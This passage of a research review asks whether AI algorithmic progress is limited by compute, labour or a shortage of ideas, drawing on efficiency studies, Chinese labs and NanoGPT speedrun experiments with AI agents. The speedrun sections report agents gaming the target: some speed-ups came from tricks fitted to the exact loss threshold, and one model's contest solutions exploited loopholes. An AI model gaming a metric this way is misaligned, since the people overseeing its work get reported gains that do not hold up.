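The conclusion that most of the gain depends on scale is more robust than the estimate of the gain's size, because it held across these sensitivity tests. The scale-dependent share may even be higher than the estimated 88%. Gundlach and colleagues treated mixture-of-experts models as a constant twofold saving, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the saving is larger and grows with scale. One puts it at sevenfold at 10^22 operations, and the other at 20-fold at 10^20. Counting even the twofold saving as scale-dependent would raise the share to about 97%.

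### Progress without new ideas

At 2017 levels of compute, the Transformer was about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM. By 2023, the Transformer with the right balance of model size and training data was about 1,300 times as efficient. This 17-fold increase amounts to 60% a year. Apart from the rebalancing, it required no new idea, because labs were running the same design at larger scale.

Measured progress in algorithmic efficiency depends on the point of comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but does not grow relative to ordinary Transformers, over which they are assumed to have a constant twofold advantage. Both figures are correct, but only the comparison with ordinary Transformers is relevant to a lab that already uses them.

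Measured efficiency can therefore rise without researchers finding new ideas, or fall without ideas running out. If a shortage of chips stopped training runs from growing, the 63% would drop to zero even if researchers were as inventive as ever. An r calculated from the earlier trend would count gains from training compute as gains from research.

Forethought uses figures from the earlier version of the paper to calculate how much growing compute contributed to efficiency gains between 2017 and 2025. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold as compute grew along its historical path, but would have risen only 155-fold with compute held at 10^18 operations. Most of that 155-fold gain came from the Transformer.

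Scale-dependence also makes large experiments more important, because they can reveal good ideas that smaller ones miss, as the near-frontier version of the compute bottleneck requires. A lab that tested the rebalancing at 10^20 operations would have seen a saving of about 20%, which is easy to dismiss as noise. At 10^23 operations, the sevenfold saving would have been obvious. The Transformer is a less clear example because its advantage was already visible in tiny models.

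### The min(A, T) model

The usual definition of effective compute assumes that capability C depends on A multiplied by T. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues offer an extreme alternative:

**C = min(A, T) · T**

The term min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. Better algorithms raise capability only while A is below T, when there is enough training compute to use them.

Suppose that A and T both equal 100, so C is 10,000. If automated researchers then multiplied A by 1,000 with training compute unchanged, the usual formula would predict a thousandfold gain in C. Under the alternative formula, C would stay at 10,000, so a software intelligence explosion on fixed training compute would stall immediately.

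The model also shows how an outsider who measures efficiency by dividing C by T can be misled, because the result is min(A, T). If A stays at 10,000 while T starts at 100 and triples every year, measured efficiency also triples every year, with no research. After just over four years, T overtakes A and measured progress stops. The outsider would probably conclude that ideas ran out that year, even though the last new idea came more than four years earlier.

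Cunningham and colleagues also answer this pessimistic reading. Labs may have found methods that suit large scale because they were scaling up. They had little reason to look for methods that needed far more compute than they had, and could not have tested them. If compute stopped growing, researchers might turn to methods that get more out of small training runs, as some academic labs already do. Economists call this directed technical change.

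If the reply is correct, past progress at small scale underestimates what a lab could achieve there if it tried. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues can't settle this, because they cover only the methods that researchers actually found.

### Better data

Many gains that people call algorithmic may come from better training data. Beren Millidge argues this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), mainly from experience in the field. For example, the Chinese model Qwen3 performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2, although their designs and training set-ups are almost identical. Millidge attributes the difference to Qwen3's training data, which are more plentiful and much closer to the tasks used to test models. Labs also spend heavily on such data. Two of their suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion.

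Millidge admits to offering no detailed evidence and proposes a test that would train old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran an experiment of this kind. They took one model recipe and one public collection of text from each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models using the combinations with up to 10^19 operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest scale, replacing the 2019 data with the 2025 data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and replacing the model recipe reduced it 3.7-fold.

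Those two savings multiply to 44-fold, but making both changes together saved only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. The contribution of data therefore depends on the order of the changes. Data account for about nine-tenths of the logarithmic gain if the new data come first and about half if the new recipe does. In either order, data mattered at least as much as model design at this scale.

Gundlach and colleagues explain all but a factor of 6.5 of the efficiency gain without data, so data seems able to account for less of it. However, they measured loss on a fixed body of text and ran no experiments on data. The online comment *I don’t think it helps support the idea that it’s data* points out that better data may show up mostly in performance on useful tasks, so the choice of tasks matters. In Patel and Han's experiment, a varied collection that included computer code and legal opinions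 did worse than older web text, probably because the benchmarks tested neither subject.

The gains from better data may also not persist at the frontier. Patel and Han note that small models have little capacity and benefit from careful filtering, whereas large ones may do better with more text of lower average quality. Forethought cites a paper finding that filtering helps less as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. Model improvements may instead help more as compute grows, because many are designed to keep very large training runs stable. However, Ho observes that capabilities improved in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependent algorithms.

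If data are the main source of progress, the consequences depend on the kind of data:

- Filtering existing web text uses up a finite stock. Most of the collections that Patel and Han tested were selections from the same crawl of the web, so gains of this kind should suffer from depletion.
- Expert answers and practice environments for AI agents take human work. Much of that work happens at outside suppliers, so a count of lab staff misses it and r comes out too high. A shortage of it would be a labour limit, though one that AI might relieve by writing the material itself.
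- Synthetic data, which one model generates to train another, take compute. As with DistilBERT, some of the apparent efficiency gain is really the uncounted compute of the larger model.

Data research may also be less limited by compute. Patel and Han credit the researcher Ryan Greenblatt with the point that automated researchers could try many versions of a dataset and keep whichever works best. Such tests take little compute if results from small models carry over to large ones, but the evidence on filtering gives reason to doubt that they do. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that the need for data would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it.

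### Measuring efficiency at more than one scale

A single growth rate for A mixes new ideas with the effect of scale. Separate measurements at a fixed small scale and at the frontier would help to pull them apart, and Cunningham and colleagues ask labs for estimates at several scales. The possible patterns suggest different explanations:

| Efficiency at a fixed small scale | Efficiency at the frontier | Likely explanation |
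|---|---|---|
| Grows steadily | Grows at the same rate | New ideas that work at every scale |
| Barely grows | Grows fast | Old methods at larger scale, or new ones that work only there |
| Grows steadily | Slows when training compute stops growing | Loss of gains from scale |
| Slows while compute and labour keep rising | Slows as well | Depletion |

The existing figures look most like the second row. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, efficiency at 10^16 operations rose only about 20-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 1.3-fold a year, compared with 2.1-fold a year when measured at compute levels that grew over time. A lab could separate the effect of new methods from that of scale by training last year's recipe with this year's compute. If the old recipe does nearly as well as the new one, most of the measured gain came from scale. This test requires one more large training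 run, although a series of medium-sized runs would give a rough answer.

Small-scale measurements could also test whether near-frontier experiments are the limit. A test at 10^19 operations always takes the same compute, unlike a full-scale test, so labs can run more small tests as they buy more chips. If ideas were as plentiful as before and only near-frontier experiments were scarce, efficiency at that small scale should grow faster and faster. Steady or slowing growth would point to a depletion of ideas or a shortage of researchers, provided that people were still trying to improve small models. Frontier labs mostly aren't trying to, so contests to train a small model quickly are a better source of evidence.

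## Records of individual innovations and of groups short of compute

An efficiency trend combines the effects of many separate changes. If the need for large experiments limits progress, each important change should have taken a lot of compute to develop, and labs with few chips should have produced fewer of them.

### The compute behind 36 innovations

Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute used to train every model in the paper that introduced it. The total for the Transformer was 4 × 10^19 operations, on one machine with eight chips. Barnett also recorded hardware capacity, meaning how many operations per second the researchers' chips could perform.

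Nine innovations took a negligible amount of compute to develop. Most of these divide the same calculation among many chips, so their inventors only had to show that it ran correctly and faster. At the other extreme, a Meta method that trains models to predict several words at once took nearly 10,000 times as much compute as the Transformer did.

Operations per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year (leaving out the negligible cases), while hardware capacity roughly doubled. Compute per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips don't explain the growth.

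Barnett then asked how many of the 36 innovations would have been possible under a limit on compute. Capping compute at the amount used to train GPT-2 would still have allowed about half of them, and so would a limit of eight H100s (Nvidia chips). Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

That average hides a strong trend. The table below sorts Barnett's list by date and applies a cap of 10^21 operations, which is roughly GPT-2's training compute:

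| Date of innovation | Number in the catalogue | Number within the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2019 | 10 | 7 |
| 2020–2022 | 12 | 8 |
| 2023 | 6 | 3 |
| 2024 | 8 | 0 |

Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 exceeded the cap by a factor of more than 60. Six of the 18 innovations that fit within 10^21 operations needed more hardware than eight H100s, so a lab under both limits could have developed only about a third of the catalogue.

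These counts may still overstate the effect of a cap, because they measure how much compute researchers used, not how much they needed. Barnett expects researchers short of compute to run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones earlier.

The growth rate also gives a rough value for m, which is 0 if useful experiments stay the same size and 1 if they grow as fast as frontier training runs. If frontier training compute rose 4.5-fold a year while experiments grew 2.53-fold, m would be about 0.6. Barnett's 95% interval for the growth rate gives a range of 0.4 to 0.8 for m. The true value is lower if researchers used more compute than they needed.

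### What published papers leave out

DeepSeek reported that the final training run of V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. Gregory Allen pointed out in testimony to the US Congress that these figures leave out hundreds of earlier experiments. Barnett's estimates also leave out earlier experiments.

Records of individual innovations also leave out much of the later testing. "Fill-in-the-middle" training, which teaches a model to supply missing text between two passages, took OpenAI 6.6 × 10^22 operations to develop in 2022. DeepSeek used another 8.6 × 10^22 to test it in 2024 before adopting it. An early paper in the catalogue on training with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process, used 5.5 × 10^21 operations, and a test on language models the following year used about 20 times as many. Finding an idea can therefore take far less compute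 than becoming confident enough to use it in an expensive model.

The catalogue may also miss the innovations that took the most compute, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run the largest experiments and no longer publish many of their methods. It excludes post-training, where reasoning models made much of their progress.

Most of these omissions make it look as if the innovations took less compute than they did. The catalogue is good evidence that people with a few chips have found important ideas, but much weaker evidence that a lab with a few chips could have picked the same 36 from all the ideas that looked promising at the time.

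### When small tests mislead

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides innovations into "compute-independent" ones, which help about equally at every scale, and "compute-dependent" ones, the paper's term for scale-dependent innovations.

They estimate from published results that the Transformer reduced the compute needed 20- to 50-fold and mixture-of-experts models reduced it 7- to 11-fold. Sparse attention, in which each word takes account of only some of the earlier words, reduced it about 5- to 7-fold. They class all three as compute-dependent. Two compute-independent changes, layer normalisation and rotary position embeddings (RoPE), each reduced it by a factor of only 1.7.

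Josephson (2025), one of the co-authors, guesses in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that compute-dependent innovations account for about 99% of the cumulative gain. On a logarithmic scale, the paper's own estimates give 86% to 89%, close to the 88% that Gundlach and colleagues found. The Transformer dominates both calculations, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. FlashAttention, a compute-independent method, makes training two to four times as fast without reducing the number of operations. Counting it as well lowers the share to between 73% and 83%.

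Josephson infers that the biggest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, which would make a software intelligence explosion harder. The Transformer fits this argument poorly. Its inventors used little compute even by the standards of Barnett's catalogue, and their smaller model beat the best earlier system for English-to-German translation with about a twentieth of that system's training compute. An innovation can be most useful at large scale and still show a clear benefit in a small test. Sanderson and colleagues accept that researchers may often first identify compute-dependent innovations in small experiments.

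Innovations that show no benefit in small models are harder cases. Multi-query attention, introduced in 2019, reduces the memory a model needs while it runs. Its first tests used mainly small models, for which memory was not a major problem, so its value became clear only as models grew.

Sanderson and colleagues also ran their own experiments, training models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The figures below are factors of compute saved, so a value below 1 means that the change did harm:

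| Change | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| RoPE | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The two compute-dependent changes went from harmful to roughly neutral, as expected from their classification. But the changes that were supposed to help at every scale lost much of their advantage when the model only doubled in size, which is the pattern Alex Paino described at OpenAI.

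The experiment's results are too unreliable to support strong conclusions. FlashAttention performs the same calculation as ordinary attention, so its apparent 6% saving in the smaller model is probably noise. The results for the larger model are also inconsistent. Sparse attention reached a lower loss than the unmodified model (3.418 against 3.542), so its saving should be above 1 by the paper's definition, but the paper reports 0.96.

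Josephson also responds to Davidson's point that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, arguing that experiments now called "small" can still use a lot of compute. A test on hundreds of H100s is small compared with a frontier training run, but few independent researchers could afford it, and it may be large enough to reveal a benefit that depends on scale. If so, useful experiments have to grow, though more slowly than frontier models, which is consistent with an m of around 0.6.

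The researcher Nathan Lambert's essay *State of play of AI progress*, published on Interconnects, describes research that depends on looking through data, building intuitions and launching training runs on a hunch, rather than on theory or extrapolation. His team at the research institute Ai2 found that a small set of examples for teaching a model to follow instructions also improved its mathematics, which he calls a lucky find. More such finds require more experiments, though Ai2 made this one despite having much less compute than OpenAI.

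### Labs with a fraction of the compute

US export controls restrict sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China, which creates a natural experiment in which capable research groups have far less compute for reasons unrelated to their ability. Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated that US labs have 10 to 100 times as much compute, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. According to one estimate in Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, OpenAI has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry.

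The most detailed account comes from minutes of a May 2026 meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors. Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, reports that DeepSeek believed it was 12 to 18 months behind the leading US companies, with about a twentieth of their computing power. Liang attributed every difference between China and the US, including in talent, to compute.

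The minutes may not be genuine. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, note that Bloomberg had not verified them, and DeepSeek has not confirmed them. But 李 and 温 (2026), in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, report that an institution that had invested in DeepSeek vouched for the content. Even if the minutes are genuine, they give the views of a founder who was raising money, partly for chips.

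A lab with fewer chips trains smaller models, so it can lag in capability without lagging in innovation. Suppose DeepSeek is 12 to 18 months behind the leaders and has a twentieth of their training compute. If algorithmic efficiency and training compute at the frontier both triple every year, effective compute grows ninefold a year, and DeepSeek's lag means it has 9 to 27 times less. The 20-fold shortage of training compute would explain nearly all of a 27-fold gap and more than all of a 9-fold gap, so DeepSeek's algorithmic efficiency would be between 26% below the leaders' and 2.2 times as high.

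Rough parity in efficiency on a twentieth of the compute seems to count heavily against a compute bottleneck. But consider what each of the three invented worlds would predict for a lab with the same number of equally good researchers:

- In the depletion world, where compute and labour both matter, the lab's efficiency would grow as fast as the leaders' but stay about 7.4 times lower.
- In the experiment-limited world, it would have no disadvantage. Its experiments and its training runs are both 20 times smaller, so it can run as many tests as the leaders at the scale of its own models.
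- In the labour-limited world, the missing chips would not matter.

So parity is what one would expect if progress were limited by near-frontier experiments, as long as "frontier" means the frontier of the lab's own models. It fits the depletion scenario only if DeepSeek gained several-fold from other people's work.

The size of the shortage is uncertain too. In 2024, ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* reported a guess by the analyst Dylan Patel that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100. According to the 2026 minutes, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000, most of them delivered in the previous two months. Either the guess was much too high or the minutes understate DeepSeek's compute.

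Chinese researchers mostly blame a shortage of chips. Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, based on Lambert's visits to most of the leading Chinese labs in 2026, describes abundant talent and progress limited everywhere by a lack of Nvidia hardware. Liang said that training people would soon fix the shortage of AI talent.

Elsewhere in the meeting, however, Liang said that exploratory research takes very few chips and that "what it needs is ideas", according to the translation in The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*. DeepSeek had many promising ideas for continual learning, which would let a model keep learning after its initial training, but had not made any of them work. Liang believed that nobody else had either. If he was right, having much more compute had not been enough for others to solve the problem.

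Liang also said that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data, and that neither money nor chips limited how fast this work could expand. Lambert found that Chinese researchers spent a lot of time building practice environments for AI agents because local suppliers did poor work. Leading US labs can pay more than $10 million for a single environment. A lab that is severely short of compute can therefore also be short of labour for one essential task, and some of the apparent effect of export controls comes from a weaker data industry.

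Compute and talent may also be hard to separate over time. A summary of the meeting in 虎嗅网's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026) attributes the talent gap to fewer chances to experiment. If researchers develop judgement by running experiments, a compute shortage leads a few years later to a talent shortage, which more chips would not fix immediately.

### Separating innovation from copying and distillation

A lab can keep up with the leaders without inventing anything. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers three ways a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute could compensate: innovating faster, copying their methods, and training on their models' outputs (loosely called distillation in the industry).

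Other groups can sometimes copy an innovation quickly and with less compute. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs produced their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's version, R1, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, compared with a very speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1. Seven months after DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a university team had a fairly close imitation that used about half the compute, although the team knew only the outline of the original design.

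These cases are weak evidence of how much compute discovery needs, because an imitator already knows that a solution exists and roughly what it looks like. Researchers also take knowledge with them when they move. *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (Johnston and Zegart, 2026) identifies 80 DeepSeek researchers who have had a US affiliation, most of whom now work in China with methods they learned in the United States. But copying has not removed the need for experiments, which still take most of the research compute at MiniMax and Z.ai. US labs can also copy what Chinese labs publish.

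Distillation probably helps followers more. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that it cuts the compute needed several-fold if the new model has to be good at many things, and far more if it only has to do well on narrow tests. It also takes little data, as about 4 billion tokens (short pieces of text) were enough to distil R1 into smaller models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on outputs from its Claude models, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens of these outputs.

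A several-fold saving would be roughly enough for DeepSeek to close the 7.4-fold gap expected in the depletion world. Its rough parity with the leaders therefore doesn't rule out that world or show that its researchers innovate as fast as those with more chips.

Methods that a lab was the first to publish are better evidence. No one could have distilled DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, a way to reduce the memory used in processing long texts, from another model's answers. DeepSeek developed five of the eight innovations from 2024 in Barnett's catalogue, although its share is inflated because the catalogue draws on DeepSeek's own model and developers tend to cite their own work. Four of the five took between 2% and 4% as much compute as training R1, so even a lab known for efficiency ran experiments that used a lot of compute relative to its frontier model.

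Academic groups produced seven of the 36 innovations. Five of these, including FlashAttention and the widely used optimiser AdamW, would fit under both of Barnett's caps, and all five date from 2022 or earlier. The two more recent ones needed either hardware equivalent to about 400 H100s or more than 10^23 operations. Important innovations may be getting harder to make with little compute, but seven cases are very few, and the move of many academics to industry could also explain the pattern.

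Epoch AI argues that the most notable innovations, such as modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of compute. Both companies also have plenty of talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. A fair comparison would count original innovations per researcher, weight them by how much compute they save, and adjust for ability. Nobody seems to have published one, so it remains unknown whether researchers with few chips innovate more slowly.

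### Larger teams and longer reference lists

Publication records give older and less direct evidence. If researchers face a growing "burden of knowledge", with more to learn before they can contribute, they should cite more papers and form larger teams of specialists. In 5,186 papers from 12 long-established AI journals and conferences, the average number of authors and the average number of references both rose between 1983 and 2023. Both rose faster in a sample of 1,422 prominent preprints, most from the last decade of that period.

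Larger teams may reflect a growing burden of knowledge, which is a form of depletion, but they fit the other two explanations equally well. If compute is the bottleneck, researchers have to pool their chips in fewer, bigger projects, and large training runs need engineers to keep them going. If labour is the limit, a lab may need several people to do what one exceptional researcher could have done alone. Teams can also grow because universities now expect students to publish more, which encourages them to collaborate, and reference lists can grow because a larger field has more papers to cite.

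Team size would be more informative if projects were compared by how much compute they use. If teams grew just as fast on theoretical papers and other work that needs very little compute, large experiments could not be the main reason for the growth.

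## Controlled tests with fixed compute

A contest with a fixed training task can distinguish running out of good ideas from needing more compute for each experiment, because its test runs don't get bigger as frontier models grow. If each further gain takes more effort, either good ideas for that task are getting harder to find or the contestants are getting worse.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The best-documented contest of this kind is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants use eight H100 chips and must reach a loss of 3.28 on a held-out sample of web text. The main track limits the model to 124 million active parameters, according to *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, but contestants can change its design, the optimiser and the code that runs on the chips. Times vary between machines, so a new entry must beat a fresh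 run of the previous record.

| Date | Training time | Speed-up since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | |
| October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | 1.8-fold |
| January 2025 | about 3 minutes | 8.3-fold |
| March 2026 | 85.6 seconds | 2.1-fold |
| October 2026, previous record | 39.9 seconds | 2.1-fold |
| October 2026, Brunborg's result | 6.7 seconds | 6-fold |

The last two times come from Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*.

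As the record time fell, the compute for a full run dropped from 6 chip-hours in May 2024 to less than 0.1 at the 39.9-second record. But the number of runs needed for a test can rise, because small gains are hard to tell from noise. A gain half the size takes about four times as many runs to detect.

### Have gains become more expensive?

In July 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated the labour cost of the records. Up to January 2025, each 1% speed-up cost about $200. After that it cost about $2,500, or 16 hours of work at $150 an hour.

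The depletion is probably less severe than it looks, because most of the early records came from techniques that other people had already invented. Once contestants had used up these ready-made ideas, they had to find their own. METR estimated that an original change took about eight times as much effort per 1% gain as a borrowed one.

Between January 2025 and April 2026 the training time halved, but the number of hours needed to cut it by a further 1% stayed about the same. In the equation for research, that implies a β of about zero. With a β of 1, the number of hours would have doubled.

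The estimate is weak because it relies on two contributors' memories of six records and on a language model's estimates of the hours from the code, which agreed only loosely with those memories. Both contributors also said that their tools and intuition improved while the remaining ideas became harder to find. These changes offset each other, so the hours per record can stay steady even when some of the good ideas have been used up.

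Compute was a small part of the cost. The two contributors set 25 records between them and each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on chips. That is at most $320 per record, compared with about $3,600 for labour. One contributor told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Under the cost-share rule, compute's elasticity in this contest is below 0.1, compared with about 0.7 estimated from the accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai.

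An apparent shortage of ideas can also be a shortage of people looking for them. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the NanoGPT speedrun record stayed near 3 minutes from January to July 2025, then fell by 20% in three months. In a comment on that post, the person who came up with most of these improvements called them "pretty surface level" and reported only six months' experience with language models, gained in their free time. Someone watching the record in June 2025 might have concluded that ideas were running out, when the contest mostly needed someone to work on it.

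Ho and Whitfill suggest checking whether progress keeps coming from the same researchers. It does in the speedrun, where 10 of the 38 contributors account for 90% of the total speed-up. This could be because talent is scarce or because few people spent much time on it.

Brunborg's result is harder to fit into any smooth trend. The 25 changes that took the record from 180.8 to 132.2 seconds saved between 0.2% and 3.6% each. Brunborg then cut the time sixfold by giving the model hints looked up from short sequences of words, a larger gain than all the earlier ones since the start of 2025 combined. The trick may help small models most, because they can memorise little themselves. Even so, the long run of small gains did not mean that no large ones remained.

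### What happened when agents joined in

AI agents can supply a sudden increase in labour while the training task stays fixed. METR proposed measuring their performance by the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and an agent make equal progress. The agent makes more progress than people only on budgets below this.

METR started six models from the March 2026 record and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of chips. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up in retesting. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made training about 1.5% and 1% faster, respectively, which gave them horizons of $3,300 and $2,300. At METR's assumed wage, $3,300 pays for 22 hours of human work.

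These horizons depend heavily on the cost of human progress. They would fall to $120 and $160 if each 1% of progress cost people only $1,000, and rise to $14,400 and $9,400 if it cost $10,000. The contest's maintainer judged that only 50% to 60% of the agents' speed-up was worth adopting. Much of the rest came from tricks fitted to the exact target, such as freezing part of the model just before it reached the required loss.

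### The apple-picking model

Why would an agent that beats people on a small budget lose to them on a larger one? Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare the agent to a robot that picks apples cheaply but can't reach the top of the tree. Let h be the share of possible improvements within the agent's reach. Then:

**share left to find = h · e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − h) · e^(−r_H·x_H)**

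Here x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find improvements within their reach. The first term covers the easier improvements, which both can find, and the second covers the harder ones, which only people can find.

Suppose there are 100 possible improvements and agents can reach 30 of them. Let r_H be 0.02 and r_A be 0.5 per $1,000. At first, agents find improvements at a rate of 15 per $1,000 and people at a rate of 2. The agents slow down as the low apples run out, and it pays to switch to people once both find the same number per dollar:

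**x_A = (1/r_A) · ln[h · (r_A − r_H) / ((1 − h) · r_H)] ≈ 4.66, or $4,660**

| Spending | Improvements found |
|---|---|
| $4,660 on people | 9 |
| $4,660 on agents | 27 |
| $9,320 on people | 17 |
| $9,320 on agents | 30 |
| $4,660 on agents, then $4,660 on people | 34 |

Doubling the spending on agents adds only about three improvements. In this example, people working alone would catch up with agents working alone at about $17,800 of spending, which is called the expenditure horizon. If a new model could reach 50 of the 100 improvements, another 20 would become available, and progress would jump and then slow again.

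The model distinguishes ideas that are exhausted for one kind of searcher from ideas that are exhausted for everyone. Someone who watched only the agents would see progress stop and wrongly conclude that ideas had run out for everyone. Counting the agents as ordinary research labour might lead to a different mistake, which is to blame compute because a huge increase in labour had little effect.

Giving stuck agents more chips would test whether compute is the bottleneck. METR's agents already had 32, and experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR expected a more efficient set-up to save money without raising the maximum speed-up by much, so the agents probably didn't get stuck for lack of experiments.

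One way to test whether ideas have run out for everyone is to have other searchers continue from the same point. The speedrun has effectively done this. METR's best agent improved on the March 2026 record by 1.5%, but by October contestants had cut more than half of the remaining time, even before Brunborg's result, so plenty of ideas were left. Some contestants may have used newer AI models without reporting it, so the gains may not be due to people alone.

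The apple-picking model can't represent a compute bottleneck because it assumes, as Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge, that progress depends only on thinking. It also treats agents as replacements for people, although people and agents working together may find things that neither would find alone.

### Stronger models reach higher

Prime Intellect, an AI company, runs agents on a separate speedrun track in which contestants try to reach the target loss in as few training steps as possible and may change little except the optimiser and training settings. In the company's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930 in two weeks. They did about 10,000 runs and used 14,000 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that is roughly $14,000 for each 1% reduction in steps.

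By August 2026, Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* had results from 153 runs by 18 models. The table shows how much of the gap between the starting point and the human record three of them closed:

| Model | After 24 hours | Best result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 (best set-up) | 24% | 52% | 3.6 days |

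GPT-5.5 closed only 8% of the gap. The final scores exaggerate the difference between Fable 5 and Opus 5, because Fable 5 had three times as long. But Fable 5 doubled its progress after the first day, so it had not levelled off by then. The agents were trying to match a record that people had already set, and their training data may have included some of the methods used to set it. METR found this problem in its own tests when one of the agents it started from a 2024 record referred to later improvements as known.

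Models differed in the same way in a contest to train an image classifier on one chip. According to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gained mostly by shortening the training schedule, while Fable introduced new changes to the best existing solution. However, some of Fable's solutions exploited loopholes in the task.

The trend continued into the autumn, when METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, mainly because it performed strongly on a restricted version of the NanoGPT speedrun. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to speed up a training script. The Fable group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Better AI labour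 clearly helped on this task, but the result doesn't show whether the Fable group also found improvements that the Opus group would never have reached.

### Little acceleration in public contests

If labour had been the limit, cheap agents should have sped up public optimisation projects in general. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) checked seven long-running series, including the speedrun and the chess program Stockfish, and in August found no clear acceleration in any of them. Stockfish kept gaining about 50 Elo points a year, and only one accepted change credited a language model. Over the same period, reports of software vulnerabilities rose sharply. OpenSSL, a widely used security library, had 6 in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026.

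The trends could be flat because agents can't find the remaining ideas. They could also be flat because people may have spent far more on running agents to find vulnerabilities than to improve chess programs, in which case most of these projects never received a labour shock. Companies also have good reason to keep better training methods secret. The speedrun's time halved between March and October, so at least one of the seven series may have started to depart from its earlier trend.

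Individual successes are easier to find. Google's AlphaEvolve made an important piece of code for training Gemini models run 23% faster. The researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work on a small language model for two days, during which it tried about 700 changes and kept about 20. The kept changes together cut the time to reach GPT-2's level by 11%. Cunningham and Shetty, who collect these cases, note that these changes mostly adjusted settings, and that Karpathy found agents "cagey" on open-ended ideas.

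None of these experiments increased labour alone. In two weeks Prime Intellect's agents used chips worth several times what METR's two contributors spent on all their records. Only the size of each run was fixed, and the agents could do any number of runs. Part of the apparent effect of AI labour therefore comes from doing more runs.

A model's ability to choose what to work on is harder to test than its ability to optimise a number. METR gave Claude Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning task, and it rediscovered four of the five main insights, while Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. METR estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to do the same as Mythos Preview. But Mythos Preview was poor at judging the quality of ideas, did too little to test its hypotheses and drew overconfident conclusions. Such gaps in research "taste" could mean that labour still limits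 progress. METR (2026) has since started testing models on a set of conceptual arguments as well as on the speedrun.

It would also help to test whether agents fail to think of ideas or fail to make them work. The design of *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) suits this, because an agent gets the code for one speedrun record and has to reproduce the next, with or without a hint about the change. If hints make a large difference, the agents are limited mainly by ideas.

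### Experiments that could settle more

Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments are now the best way to make progress on these questions. They propose, among other tests, giving researchers randomly assigned compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. A university or charity could afford to do this on the speedrun. Sixty people working 40 hours each would cost $360,000 at METR's wage, and compute budgets of 10, 100 and 1,000 chip-hours would add only about $44,000.

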